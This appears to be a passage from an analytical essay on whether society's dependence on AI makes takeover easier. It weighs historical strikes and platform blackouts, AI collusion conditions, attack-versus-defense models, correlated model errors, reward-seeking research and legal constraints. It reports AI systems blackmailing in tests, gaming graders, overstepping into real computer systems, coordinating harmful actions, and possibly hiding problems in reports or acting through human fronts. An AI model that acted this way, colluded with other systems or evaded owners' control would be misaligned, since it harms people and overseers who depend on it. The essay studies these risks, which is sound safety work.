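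The controllers had little outside help. Strikes by federal employees were illegal, the pilots' union did not join them, and many Americans had limited sympathy for people who already earned more than they did. Courts fined PATCO and jailed a few of its local leaders, and in October the government stripped the union of its right to represent controllers. The strike failed even though the controllers demanded much less than the fall of a government, so a modest demand isn't enough for success.

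### Facebook and Starlink

Companies have used the same kind of leverage. In early 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a proposed law that would make large platforms pay publishers for news. Australians depended heavily on Google, but Microsoft then publicly supported the law and offered to expand its rival search engine, Bing. Google ended up signing deals with publishers.

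Facebook went further and blocked news for its Australian users on February 18. The block also took down the pages of health departments and emergency services during a pandemic, which caused an uproar. Five days later the company agreed to restore news, after the government promised amendments that would make it easier for a platform to avoid the law's toughest rules by striking its own deals. Parliament passed the amended law that week. Facebook had won a real concession but had not stopped the law, and it signed deals with publishers. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, said it would not renew them.

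Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news there that August. When wildfires forced tens of thousands of people from their homes, officials asked Meta to lift the block, and it refused. Canada kept the law. Google negotiated a fixed payment of 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta paid nothing, and its block was still in place two years later. Both sides could hold out because neither needed the other very much. Meta said news made up less than three percent of what Canadians saw in their feeds, and Canadians could still read newspapers' own websites. The publishers, who had relied on Facebook for readers, suffered most.

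Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, was much more serious. Starlink became available in Ukraine days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on it for communications and for flying drones. In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with sea drones that used Starlink. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea. He later corrected his account to say that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown of coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

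In the Crimean episode, Musk, a private citizen, decided whether a country at war could carry out a particular attack, and he did so without making any threat. Ukraine could not get an equivalent service from anyone else in time. It could also put little pressure on Musk, because his company was under American jurisdiction and would have survived without Ukraine's business.

Musk influenced how Ukraine fought but never came close to governing it. In October 2022 he said that SpaceX could not keep paying for Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely, then reversed himself a day or so later, and in 2023 the US Defense Department signed a contract for the service. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, though he added that he would never do so. Poland's foreign minister replied that Poland was paying for much of Ukraine's service and would look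 for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Finding another source was Emerson's second remedy, but other satellite companies had far less capacity.

### Vetoes and lasting control

Only the strikers of 1974 brought down a government, and they had almost every advantage. Nobody could quickly replace the power workers. The strikers wanted to remove the executive, which required other people only to give up. Much of the population supported them, and the British government was reluctant to use soldiers against them. In 1981, the government was willing to dismiss the controllers and had substitutes ready. Musk didn't need popular support, but he was only refusing a single request, not trying to change who ran the country.

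These few famous cases can't show how often suppliers win, but they suggest that withholding a service works better for stopping things than for running them. The 1974 strikers could end one government, Musk could prevent an attack, and Facebook could soften a law it had tried to block. Ruling a country requires getting other people to carry out a long series of decisions, and threatening a blackout is a clumsy way to do that.

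Defenders of the thesis can reasonably reply that a misaligned AI system's most important early demand might also be a veto. It would demand that people not switch it off, retrain it or limit its access, and human suppliers have succeeded with limited, negative demands of this sort. The cases show that a supplier may be able to gain time this way. None shows a supplier using that time to establish lasting control, though none of these suppliers seems to have been trying to.

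### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

Emerson's rule is about power over other people. Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things. He argues that much of the worry about AI takeover starts from power-to. The money and computing power that a misaligned AI might gather are examples of power-to.

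AI systems will probably seek power, but given this distinction, it doesn't follow that people will lose it. People do lose power, by definition, if AI gains power over them against their interests. However, AI systems would mainly seek power-to, which one party can gain without another losing any. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer and gets rich can now do more, and so can everyone who would have died.

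AI systems might still take power from people as a means to something else, such as getting human labor or preventing people from shutting them down or building a rival system. Bales argues that this requires AI to fall within a "Goldilocks zone". The AI must be capable enough to control people, but a system that capable may not need their work or be threatened by their resistance, and so may have little reason to control them. If capabilities improve gradually, AI will probably pass through this zone, but Bales thinks it may not exist.

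Even within the zone, force might not be the best option. Nations often find it cheaper to trade for what another country produces than to conquer it. An AI system that used force would risk retaliation by people aided by other AI systems, so it might prefer to pay for human labor. Bales cites research on war in which trade between two countries seems to make war between them less likely, but having many trading partners can make it more likely, because no single partner is then essential. Peaceful trade might therefore restrain a single advanced AI more than it would restrain one of many. With many systems, though, people could ally with some against others.

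People could also lose out without AI controlling anybody. A system with very ambitious, open-ended goals might take the land, energy and materials that people need, even if it were too strong to need their labor. Bales thinks this danger depends heavily on AI having such goals, and nobody has established that it will. He considers the overall question unsettled and is skeptical of the more apocalyptic claims.

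Essential services are a special case because power-to and power-over tend to occur together in them. The software at the water plant gains power-to when it learns to run the pumps more cheaply than any engineer could, and the town benefits. But once the engineers retire, the town depends on the software, and by Emerson's rule the software has power over the town whether or not it uses it. Bales accepts that people would plausibly be under AI's power in this potential sense if they handed capable systems control of crucial military and economic functions, and the systems used that control to gain wealth and political power. He is less sure that the systems would use their power over people. Dependence helps explain how AI could get this power, but not whether it would have a reason to use it.

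### Strikers and machines

The people in these cases were vulnerable in ways that an AI system might not be. The American government could fire the controllers, most of whom had mortgages to pay, and jail their leaders. The equivalent for an AI system is switching it off, which also ends the service unless someone has a substitute. Bargaining is possible in principle, as Bales's discussion of trade suggests, but people would have to know the system's goals and have some reason to believe it would keep the agreement.

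Strikers also have to live with the results of a strike, which puts pressure on them to settle. The power workers of 1974 lost electricity in their own homes too. The Irish News' *June 8 1974* quotes a statement in which Rees complained afterward that Northern Ireland had inflicted the damage on itself. An AI system doesn't need drinking water or a working toilet, although it does need electricity and replacement chips. People also couldn't count on some of the AI operators refusing to take part, as the workers at Ballylumford did. If copies of one model ran every power station, they might all make the same choice.

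Other differences would put a hostile AI system at a disadvantage. The 1974 strikers had hundreds of thousands of sympathizers and men to block the roads, while an AI system would start without a community behind it and would have to recruit human allies. A government would also find it easier to act against machines than against its own citizens, since soldiers could occupy a data center without shooting anyone. But the British army took over filling stations in 1974 without great difficulty and still couldn't supply as much fuel and electricity as the strikers.

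## Do many AI providers make takeover harder?

The Ulster strikers of 1974 could paralyze Northern Ireland because one group of workers ran its power stations. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis point out that no AI system has a position like that, because rival companies and countries supply AI. A town might use one provider's model to run its water plant, another's to schedule its hospital and a third's to handle its payments. If the water plant's model turned hostile, it would control only part of what the town needs, and the town could hire another provider to run the plant. The other systems could also help people resist, for example by tracing the hostile model's changes, writing replacement software and defending the networks it tried to enter.

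If this argument is right, dependence on AI in general matters much less than dependence on any one system, and a society could use AI for nearly everything and still be hard to take over. The strength of the argument depends on how independent the systems are from one another.

### The market in 2026

Buyers of AI have plenty of choice at the end of 2026. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, also develop large models. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, but many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A town that ran its water plant on a downloaded model would still have the software if the provider cut it off.

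Large customers use several models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025, and 37 percent said their companies used five or more. But a company may use one model to write code and another to answer customers, in which case neither is a fallback for the other. Several of its models may also come from the same provider. Another investment firm, Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had about three-quarters of the business market. Only 11 percent of the customers it surveyed had changed providers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Many of those who stayed were probably satisfied, so the figures don't show how many could have switched in an emergency.

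How long it takes to switch AI providers depends on the job. A shop can replace the chatbot on its website in an afternoon. Replacing a model that runs a water plant would take longer, because the new model would need connections to the sensors and pumps, permission to use them and months of testing. A town could avoid most of the delay by keeping a second provider's model ready, at extra cost.

The other providers also need spare capacity to take on new customers. Suppose three providers each serve a third of the market, and each normally uses 80 percent of its computing capacity. If one of them stops, the other two together can take on only half of its work. That might be enough if water plants and hospitals moved first and students wanting homework help waited, but somebody would have to decide this beforehand. Rival providers may also buy the same chips and rent computers from the same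 cloud companies, so a shortage or an outage could hit several of them at once.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

A hostile system might get around these obstacles by recruiting its rivals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI researchers have been too quick to assume that advanced systems would band together against people. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists conditions that make collusion easy and the opposite conditions that make it hard.

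| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| only a few systems need to take part | many systems need to take part |
| it can succeed even if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | the systems differ, and some have opposing goals |
| any system can communicate with any other | information flows only through a few limited channels |
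| the systems make repeated decisions and can see what the others do | each system decides once and sees little of what the others do |
| all the systems know that these conditions hold | the systems don't share knowledge of their situation |

Whether having many AI providers makes takeover harder may depend mostly on what a single refusal can prevent. Suppose ten AI inspectors check the software at a water plant, and any of them can raise the alarm. A hostile system would need all ten to keep quiet. If each had a 90 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would is only about 35 percent. But if the hostile system could cause a blackout with the help of the AI systems at just six of ten power companies, refusals by the other four wouldn't stop it.

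Drexler thinks developers can easily arrange the conditions that make collusion hard, and often have other reasons to do so. For example, a company that wants good answers will ask several different models and have others look for mistakes. He recommends having some models compete to propose plans and others compete to criticize them. People then choose a plan, specialized agents carry out small parts of it, and separate systems monitor the work. No single model has to be trustworthy, because a model that lies risks being exposed by another.

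But Drexler's argument is mainly about question-answering systems in an arrangement designed to prevent collusion, and he claims only that such arrangements are possible. Nobody designed the AI market as a whole, and it meets several of the conditions that make collusion easy. A few providers dominate it. Their models have learned from much of the same text, and many of them work on the internet, where communication is hard to control. AI agents increasingly do long jobs that involve repeated dealings with other agents. Each provider also runs a huge number of copies of the same model, which Drexler would treat as a single source of information for some purposes.

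Even so, rival companies' systems would find it difficult to collude. A hostile model looking for allies has to reveal something about its plans, and the model it approaches might report it, either because that model is not misaligned or because exposing a competitor would earn people's trust. The supposed ally might also be a person pretending to be an AI. Systems could reassure each other by revealing how they work inside, but methods that let one AI verify another's intentions would probably help people verify them too.

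### Yudkowsky's reply and the colonial analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, replied to Drexler that people would be arrogant to think they could keep 20 systems much smarter than themselves from cooperating. If all 20 would do better by working together than by betraying each other, they have a strong reason to find a way to cooperate, possibly one that people haven't thought of. He accepted that some possible group of 20 would fail to cooperate, but thought that getting a result useful to humanity from their disagreement would be a separate problem.

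Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky found it plausible that developers could keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating, but asked how those systems could protect the world from stronger ones arriving six months later. Drexler replied that they could help people build defenses first, using far more resources than a later attacker would have. So Yudkowsky's reply is strongest for AI that far surpasses people, and such AI might not need people to depend on it. Drexler's conditions could matter a lot for less capable systems.

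People who expect AI systems to cooperate also point to colonial history. European powers often fought each other, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. In 1900, rivals including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Japan sent troops to China together to put down the Boxer Rebellion. Local rulers could not count on the balance of power between Europeans, or the rules Europeans used among themselves, to protect them. AI systems might similarly compete fiercely with each other and still make deals that leave people out.

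The history is more mixed than the analogy suggests. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies to a common border. Ethiopia bought weapons from several European countries and used them to defeat Italy in 1896. In North America, the Iroquois Confederacy played the British and French against each other for decades, then lost much of its bargaining power when France gave up its territory there in 1763. Rivalry among stronger powers helped these peoples, but only while the rivalry lasted and at least one power gained from their survival.

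The colonial powers could also agree fairly easily because they wanted things they could divide, such as land and trade. Misaligned systems with very ambitious goals might find it harder to compromise. If each wanted to decide the whole future, each would be a threat to the others, and any alliance would last only until one saw a chance to strike first. People might benefit from this rivalry, or they might be harmed in the fighting.

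### If one system overpowers the rest

A hostile system wouldn't need allies if it could defeat its rivals. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein built a simple model of this possibility. In the model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first AI capable of seizing power starts to prepare an attack. A second AI reaches the same level later and starts to prepare a defense. The first AI wins if the attack takes less time than the second AI's lag and its defense put together:

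attack time < lag time + defense time

If the attack takes 30 days, the second AI is 15 days behind, and a defense takes three days, the defense is ready on day 18, in time to stop the attack. If the attack takes six days and the second AI is 60 days behind, the defense comes far too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allowed for some uncertainty in these numbers and found that the first AI's chance of winning was about 0.3 percent in the first example and almost 100 percent in the second.

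More providers should shorten the lag. The small differences between the leading companies' models in 2026 suggest that it is already short, although companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Dependence probably makes attacks faster, since it gives systems access in advance. It may also speed up defense if the defending system has access to the same equipment, but a defender that looks after only the hospitals might have no access to the pumps. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacks on computer systems will often be quicker to prepare than defenses, at least when neither side has invested much. In their model, if attacks are quicker to prepare, the first AI wins however short the lag is.

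They would still prefer a world with many powerful AI systems to a world with one. If each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, then a takeover by a single system gives people a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. With many systems, about a tenth would be on people's side, and people might survive by joining a coalition. They accept that people could also become casualties of a long war between AI systems.

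This comparison assumes that each system's values are largely independent of the others'. If every company used the same training method, and that method had a 10 percent chance of working, there would probably be either many friendly systems or none. Having many systems would then be little better than having one.

### Three providers and a common cause

The same problem affects ordinary backups. Suppose a town pays three providers for systems that can each run its water plant, and each system has a 10 percent chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that half of each system's risk comes from a common cause, such as a flaw in training data that all three providers used. The chance that all three fail is then about 5 percent, because the common cause disables them together. That is about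 50 times the earlier figure, even though each system is as reliable as before.

With the common cause, a fourth provider would barely reduce the chance of total failure, which would stay at about 5 percent. If the failures were independent, the chance would fall to 0.01 percent. Even if only a tenth of each provider's risk were shared, the original three would still all fail about 1 percent of the time.

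The calculation for a takeover also depends on how many systems a hostile AI would need. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the three providers fails is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single provider. If "failing" means turning hostile, and one hostile system could do irreparable harm by itself, adding providers increases the risk. Having many providers protects against a takeover only when the takeover needs most of them, or when the loyal systems can stop the hostile one.

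### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers can't yet measure how often models would turn hostile together, but they can measure how often models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models that had answered 12,032 questions for a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the average was 42 percent. Models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed 13 percent of the time. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 questions for Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance.

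Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced how often they made the same mistakes. After controlling for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and about 2 points more often on Helm. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So a customer who picks the best model from each of several companies may get less variety than one who picks worse models, and variety could shrink as AI improves.

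Such agreement also makes models less useful for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was especially large for models from the same company. They also simulated hiring, with 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked them independently.

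*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation comes from the events themselves, because when something surprising happens, every forecaster who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently.

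### What counts as too much agreement

The same difficulty affects the leaderboard results. Two models may both miss a question because it is hard, rather than because they learned the same mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the result depends on what researchers expect independent models to do. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study.

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. Under a simple baseline, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 4 percent, so they would match on 68 percent. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of the rest correctly. Each still scores 80 percent overall, but now they match on 76 percent. The extra agreement comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

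When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement on both leaderboards shrank dramatically. For some pairs of models it became slightly negative, meaning they agreed less than expected. The models may be more independent than they looked, or the new baseline may be hiding real similarity, because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers and a mistake that every model makes looks just like a hard question. For example, OpenAI's models probably have a lot in common, but they hardly seemed related until the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right for Helm, and they proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

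The choice of baseline may not matter much to the town with three backups. If all three systems fail on a rare pump fault, the plant stops whether they learned the same mistake or the fault was simply hard. The baseline matters more to someone trying to prevent such failures, because more varied training might correct a shared mistake but wouldn't make a hard fault easy.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically why varied training data can be so important. Training several models on the same data can help when they fail because of chance differences in how they learned, but not when they fail because the data left something out. Suppose one pump record in 1,000 shows a certain fault. If three providers all train on the same 2,000 records, there is about a 14 percent chance that those records contain no examples of the fault, in which case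 none of the models can learn about it from them. If each provider collects its own 2,000 records, the chance that all three sets miss the fault is about 0.25 percent.

Customers may be able to choose models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the answers that 38 models gave to 100 open-ended prompts. They used file compression to measure how much structure two models' answers shared, after allowing for the answers' length and the characters used. Pairs that shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The relationship was modest, but groups of five models chosen using this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Choosing models because their answers differed in meaning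 did not bring the same benefit. Tieman and Markou conclude that the number of providers is a poor guide to whether a group of AI systems will fail together.

### Model lineages

Models from different companies may be alike partly because some of them learned from each other. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies commonly do this with their own models, but it also happens between companies. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. If the accusation is right, some American and Chinese models belong to the same lineage.

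Customers may have no way to find out which models are related. Kim and colleagues found two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no public information explaining the connection.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's behavior as well as its mistakes. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026), two researchers at Google DeepMind, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained to imitate example answers, such as frequent confusion about the date and resorting to blackmail in a highly artificial test scenario. Both traits came largely from the model that had written the examples. Deleting suspicious examples often worked surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts,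 having a different model write the answers removed the traits, while leaving those prompts out did not.

Blackmailing someone in a test is closer to what a takeover would involve than giving a wrong answer about chemistry, but it is only one behavior in one contrived situation. A student model that inherits it hasn't necessarily inherited a long-term goal that it would pursue together with its teacher. Still, this research suggests that if a popular teacher model did develop hostile aims, developers couldn't count on filtering them out of its students.

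### Shared errors and shared aims

Most of this evidence concerns mistakes, and two systems can make the same mistakes without having the same goals. Two models that give the same wrong answers on a biology test could work for rival companies and try to defeat each other. Systems that make different mistakes could also share a goal, just as people with very different knowledge often join the same conspiracy. The studies of shared errors are therefore good evidence that several providers could fail at once or miss the same warning sign, but only weak evidence that their systems would cooperate in a takeover.

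Evidence about how training shapes motives is more relevant. Developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

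To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and reversed the two preferences for the other copy. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, without any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 percent and 9 percent. The model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward as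 training went on.

This doesn't seem to be limited to OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues also point to early versions of one of Anthropic's Claude models, which speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit it. There are also reasons to expect reward-seeking in rival companies' models even if those models have no common ancestor. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how a trait that developers didn't intend to reward can still spread during training, roughly when outputs that show it also tend to score well.

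A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests why reward-seeking might be such a trait. An AI trained on only a few kinds of task can learn a separate trick for each, but when there are many kinds, working out what the grader rewards is more useful because it helps with all of them. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work across many tasks. Competing companies all want models that can do many kinds of work, so they might all push their models in this direction.

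But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. OpenAI also found that rewarding a small amount of beneficial behavior in one area made a model more truthful and more open to correction in areas where it had received no such training. If rival companies make similar choices, their models may be trustworthy for the same reasons.

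Even if every provider's models did seek reward, they wouldn't necessarily share a goal. In the standard case that Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes, a model wants a high score on its current task. It gains nothing when another company's model scores well, and it has little reason to join a plot that would take years. Reward-seekers might cooperate if they saw a way to seize control of their own grading and needed each other's help to do it. Højmark and colleagues also include models that want a good score only to protect some other aim, and those might be more patient.

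A reward-seeker may also behave well as long as people can check its work. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that considers cheating on a programming test, realizes that a grader would probably catch it, and decides not to. Five providers could all have models like this, and their products would all look reliable. If people then came to depend on AI so heavily that they could no longer check its work, the models might all start to cheat without any agreement between them.

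### The incidents of 2026

Models from several companies misbehaved in similar ways in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

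These incidents are strong evidence against the idea that different companies' models will fail in different ways. A town that bought from all three companies still might not have had a model that stayed within its limits. The incidents are much weaker evidence that the models share aims. The models overstepped their limits while working on tests that people had given them, which requires no common plan. A model that is reckless about finishing its task might be just as reckless in attacking another company's model if somebody told it to.

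Tieman and Markou describe another incident that year, a hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents did coordinate on harmful activity that none of their operators had approved. Few of the agents refused. Tieman and Markou use the incident to illustrate how nearly identical agents can all fail together. It fits Drexler's view that similar systems collude more easily, and it undermines any hope that AI agents couldn't organize themselves. It doesn't show that agents from competing providers would coordinate too.

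Reward-seeking may not fully explain what happened either. Schoen, a researcher on the o3 experiment, noted that some of the agents did not behave as if each simply wanted a high score on its own task, and considers these cases the most important thing to understand in any further investigation. The models in the experiment had almost certainly never trained alongside other agents, whereas newer models presumably have. If training in teams teaches models to help other agents even when they don't benefit themselves, it could weaken one of the main obstacles to collusion, particularly if the models don't distinguish between their own provider's agents and everyone else's.

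## How far do legal title and formal authority constrain AI systems?

Even if AI systems from rival providers did cooperate against people, they would own nothing and hold no public office. Companies own the computers they run on and hold the bank accounts and contracts. An owner who dislikes what a system is doing can lawfully replace it, and can call on the courts and the police if someone interferes. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis think this would make it hard for a hostile system to turn control of a water plant into lasting power. It could not buy a data center without a name to put on the deed, or pay the electricity bill without a bank that accepted it as a customer.

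Albania came close to giving an AI system formal authority in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that a chatbot called Diella would join the cabinet and take charge of public contracts. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, so a person still had the legal power to switch it off. Much of the dispute about legal title is over separate questions, such as how much Rama would know about a contract Diella had awarded.

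### Income without wages

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, defends a version of the skeptics' argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people may stop earning wages once AI does their work. But some people would still own land, companies and machines, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people.

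If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson thinks competition might keep them very low. Suppose an AI bookkeeper charges $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. With more computers, more copies can run, and they undercut each other until the price is close to $2. A bookkeeper that pays for its own computing then has almost nothing left to save. If AI systems kept earning more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

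Davidson also doesn't see why competition would push anyone to let AI own property. A factory owner who wants to keep up with rivals can let AI run the whole business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Similarly, presidents and the heads of AI companies would keep their formal powers, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose those powers. Davidson expects power to become concentrated in far fewer people's hands, which worries him. But he guesses that a future where everyone loses power even though AI is well aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

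Critics objected online that the point about wages would also mean that no company could ever grow. Some companies earn more than their costs and use the money to build lasting advantages. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of computing, though he thought they might come close.

A different objection from the same discussion, which seems more serious, is that AI systems could blur the line between business expenses and their own consumption. An AI managing a company might order far more computers than the company needs and record them as an investment. The AI would own none of them, and the tax office would see nothing to tax. Davidson found this an interesting way for the economy to shift toward what AI systems favor, and noted that it could happen even if nobody paid them wages.

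Jan Kulveit, who led the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", argued that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A co-author added that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still work, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. In an economy without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, depending on courts and tax offices that AI might also run.

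Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will gradually acquire property just because they do the work. It is much less reassuring about takeover, because he mostly discusses AI that is reasonably well aligned. He says that AI could invest on people's behalf "absent sabotage from misaligned AI", but a system trying to take over would commit that sabotage. He also says that wealth and formal power would protect people much less if nobody had solved alignment.

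### Honesty, property and war

One commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues tried to state what must remain true for owners and officials to stay in charge.

- AI systems are honest enough that their creators can easily prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they are aligned.
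- There is no global war so desperate that people would risk destroying humanity to win it.

If all this holds, owners will know what their AI systems are doing and can put them to other uses, and politicians can change a system that is obviously doing harm. The commenter wasn't sure it would. He put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against its developers at perhaps 20 percent, and thought gross lying was possible even without scheming. He also agreed with the paper that any of these conditions would be hard to restore once lost.

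One of the paper's authors replied that AI might be denied property rights in law but have them in practice. Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, and those decisions become harder to supervise. Software that chooses a company's suppliers, negotiates with them and pays them uses the company's money much as an owner would. The author expected the condition about rights to fail first. The condition about war might fail without an actual war, since the prospect of one could pressure governments to hand over decisions too.

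The author also doubted that owners know what happens in their name. He knew very little about what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and thought many chief executives didn't understand most of what went on in their own firms. The commenter answered that shareholders still get the profits and are happy to buy more shares. That is true, but shareholders can safely know little because auditors, regulators and journalists monitor the companies. If AI took over those jobs too, the owners' ignorance would matter more.

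Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI doesn't need legal rights if it can find a person willing to lend theirs. That person could open a bank account or sign a lease for it in exchange for a share of the money. In a loose sense, people have already given money to a chatbot. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. A cryptocurrency it promoted later made its holdings worth millions of dollars on paper, although its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

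An AI system could also use a company as a front. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows a person to set up a company, write an agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Some scholars propose giving AI systems property rights so that a system with strange goals could pursue them by trading and would have less reason to deceive people. Davidson would want a person to ultimately own any company run by AI unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

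These replies show that a hostile system could use money and property without owning any. But this access is less secure than ownership, because police can arrest the person who signed the lease and a bank can freeze the account. How much this constrains the system depends on whether someone with legal authority would notice the arrangement and act to end it.

### From a signature to a closed valve

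A legal right gives its holder control when someone gives an order, people or machines carry it out, and someone checks that they did. Suppose a mayor orders the town's water plant to stop using its software. In a plant with little automation, the manager receives the order, engineers switch the pumps to manual, and an inspector confirms the change. Automation could interfere with any of these steps.

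The mayor might never give the order. The council relies on a weekly report about chlorine levels, and if the software writes it, the report may omit a problem with the software. Even a suspicious council has to turn a general wish, such as relying less on the software, into detailed instructions. If an AI assistant drafts those instructions, the mayor may sign something that changes very little.

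Even if the mayor gives a clear order, someone has to be able to carry it out. The retired engineers can't, at least not this week. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this problem as authority without a workable alternative. The mayor could give the order to the software instead, but that works only if the software obeys.

Checking whether orders are carried out is the easiest part to protect. A control screen might show that the pumps are in manual mode while the software is still adjusting them, and an inspector who only looks at the screen would miss this. But a chlorine test kit costs very little, and a mechanical gauge on the main pipe doesn't depend on any software. A town that kept a few such instruments would at least find out when its orders had no effect.

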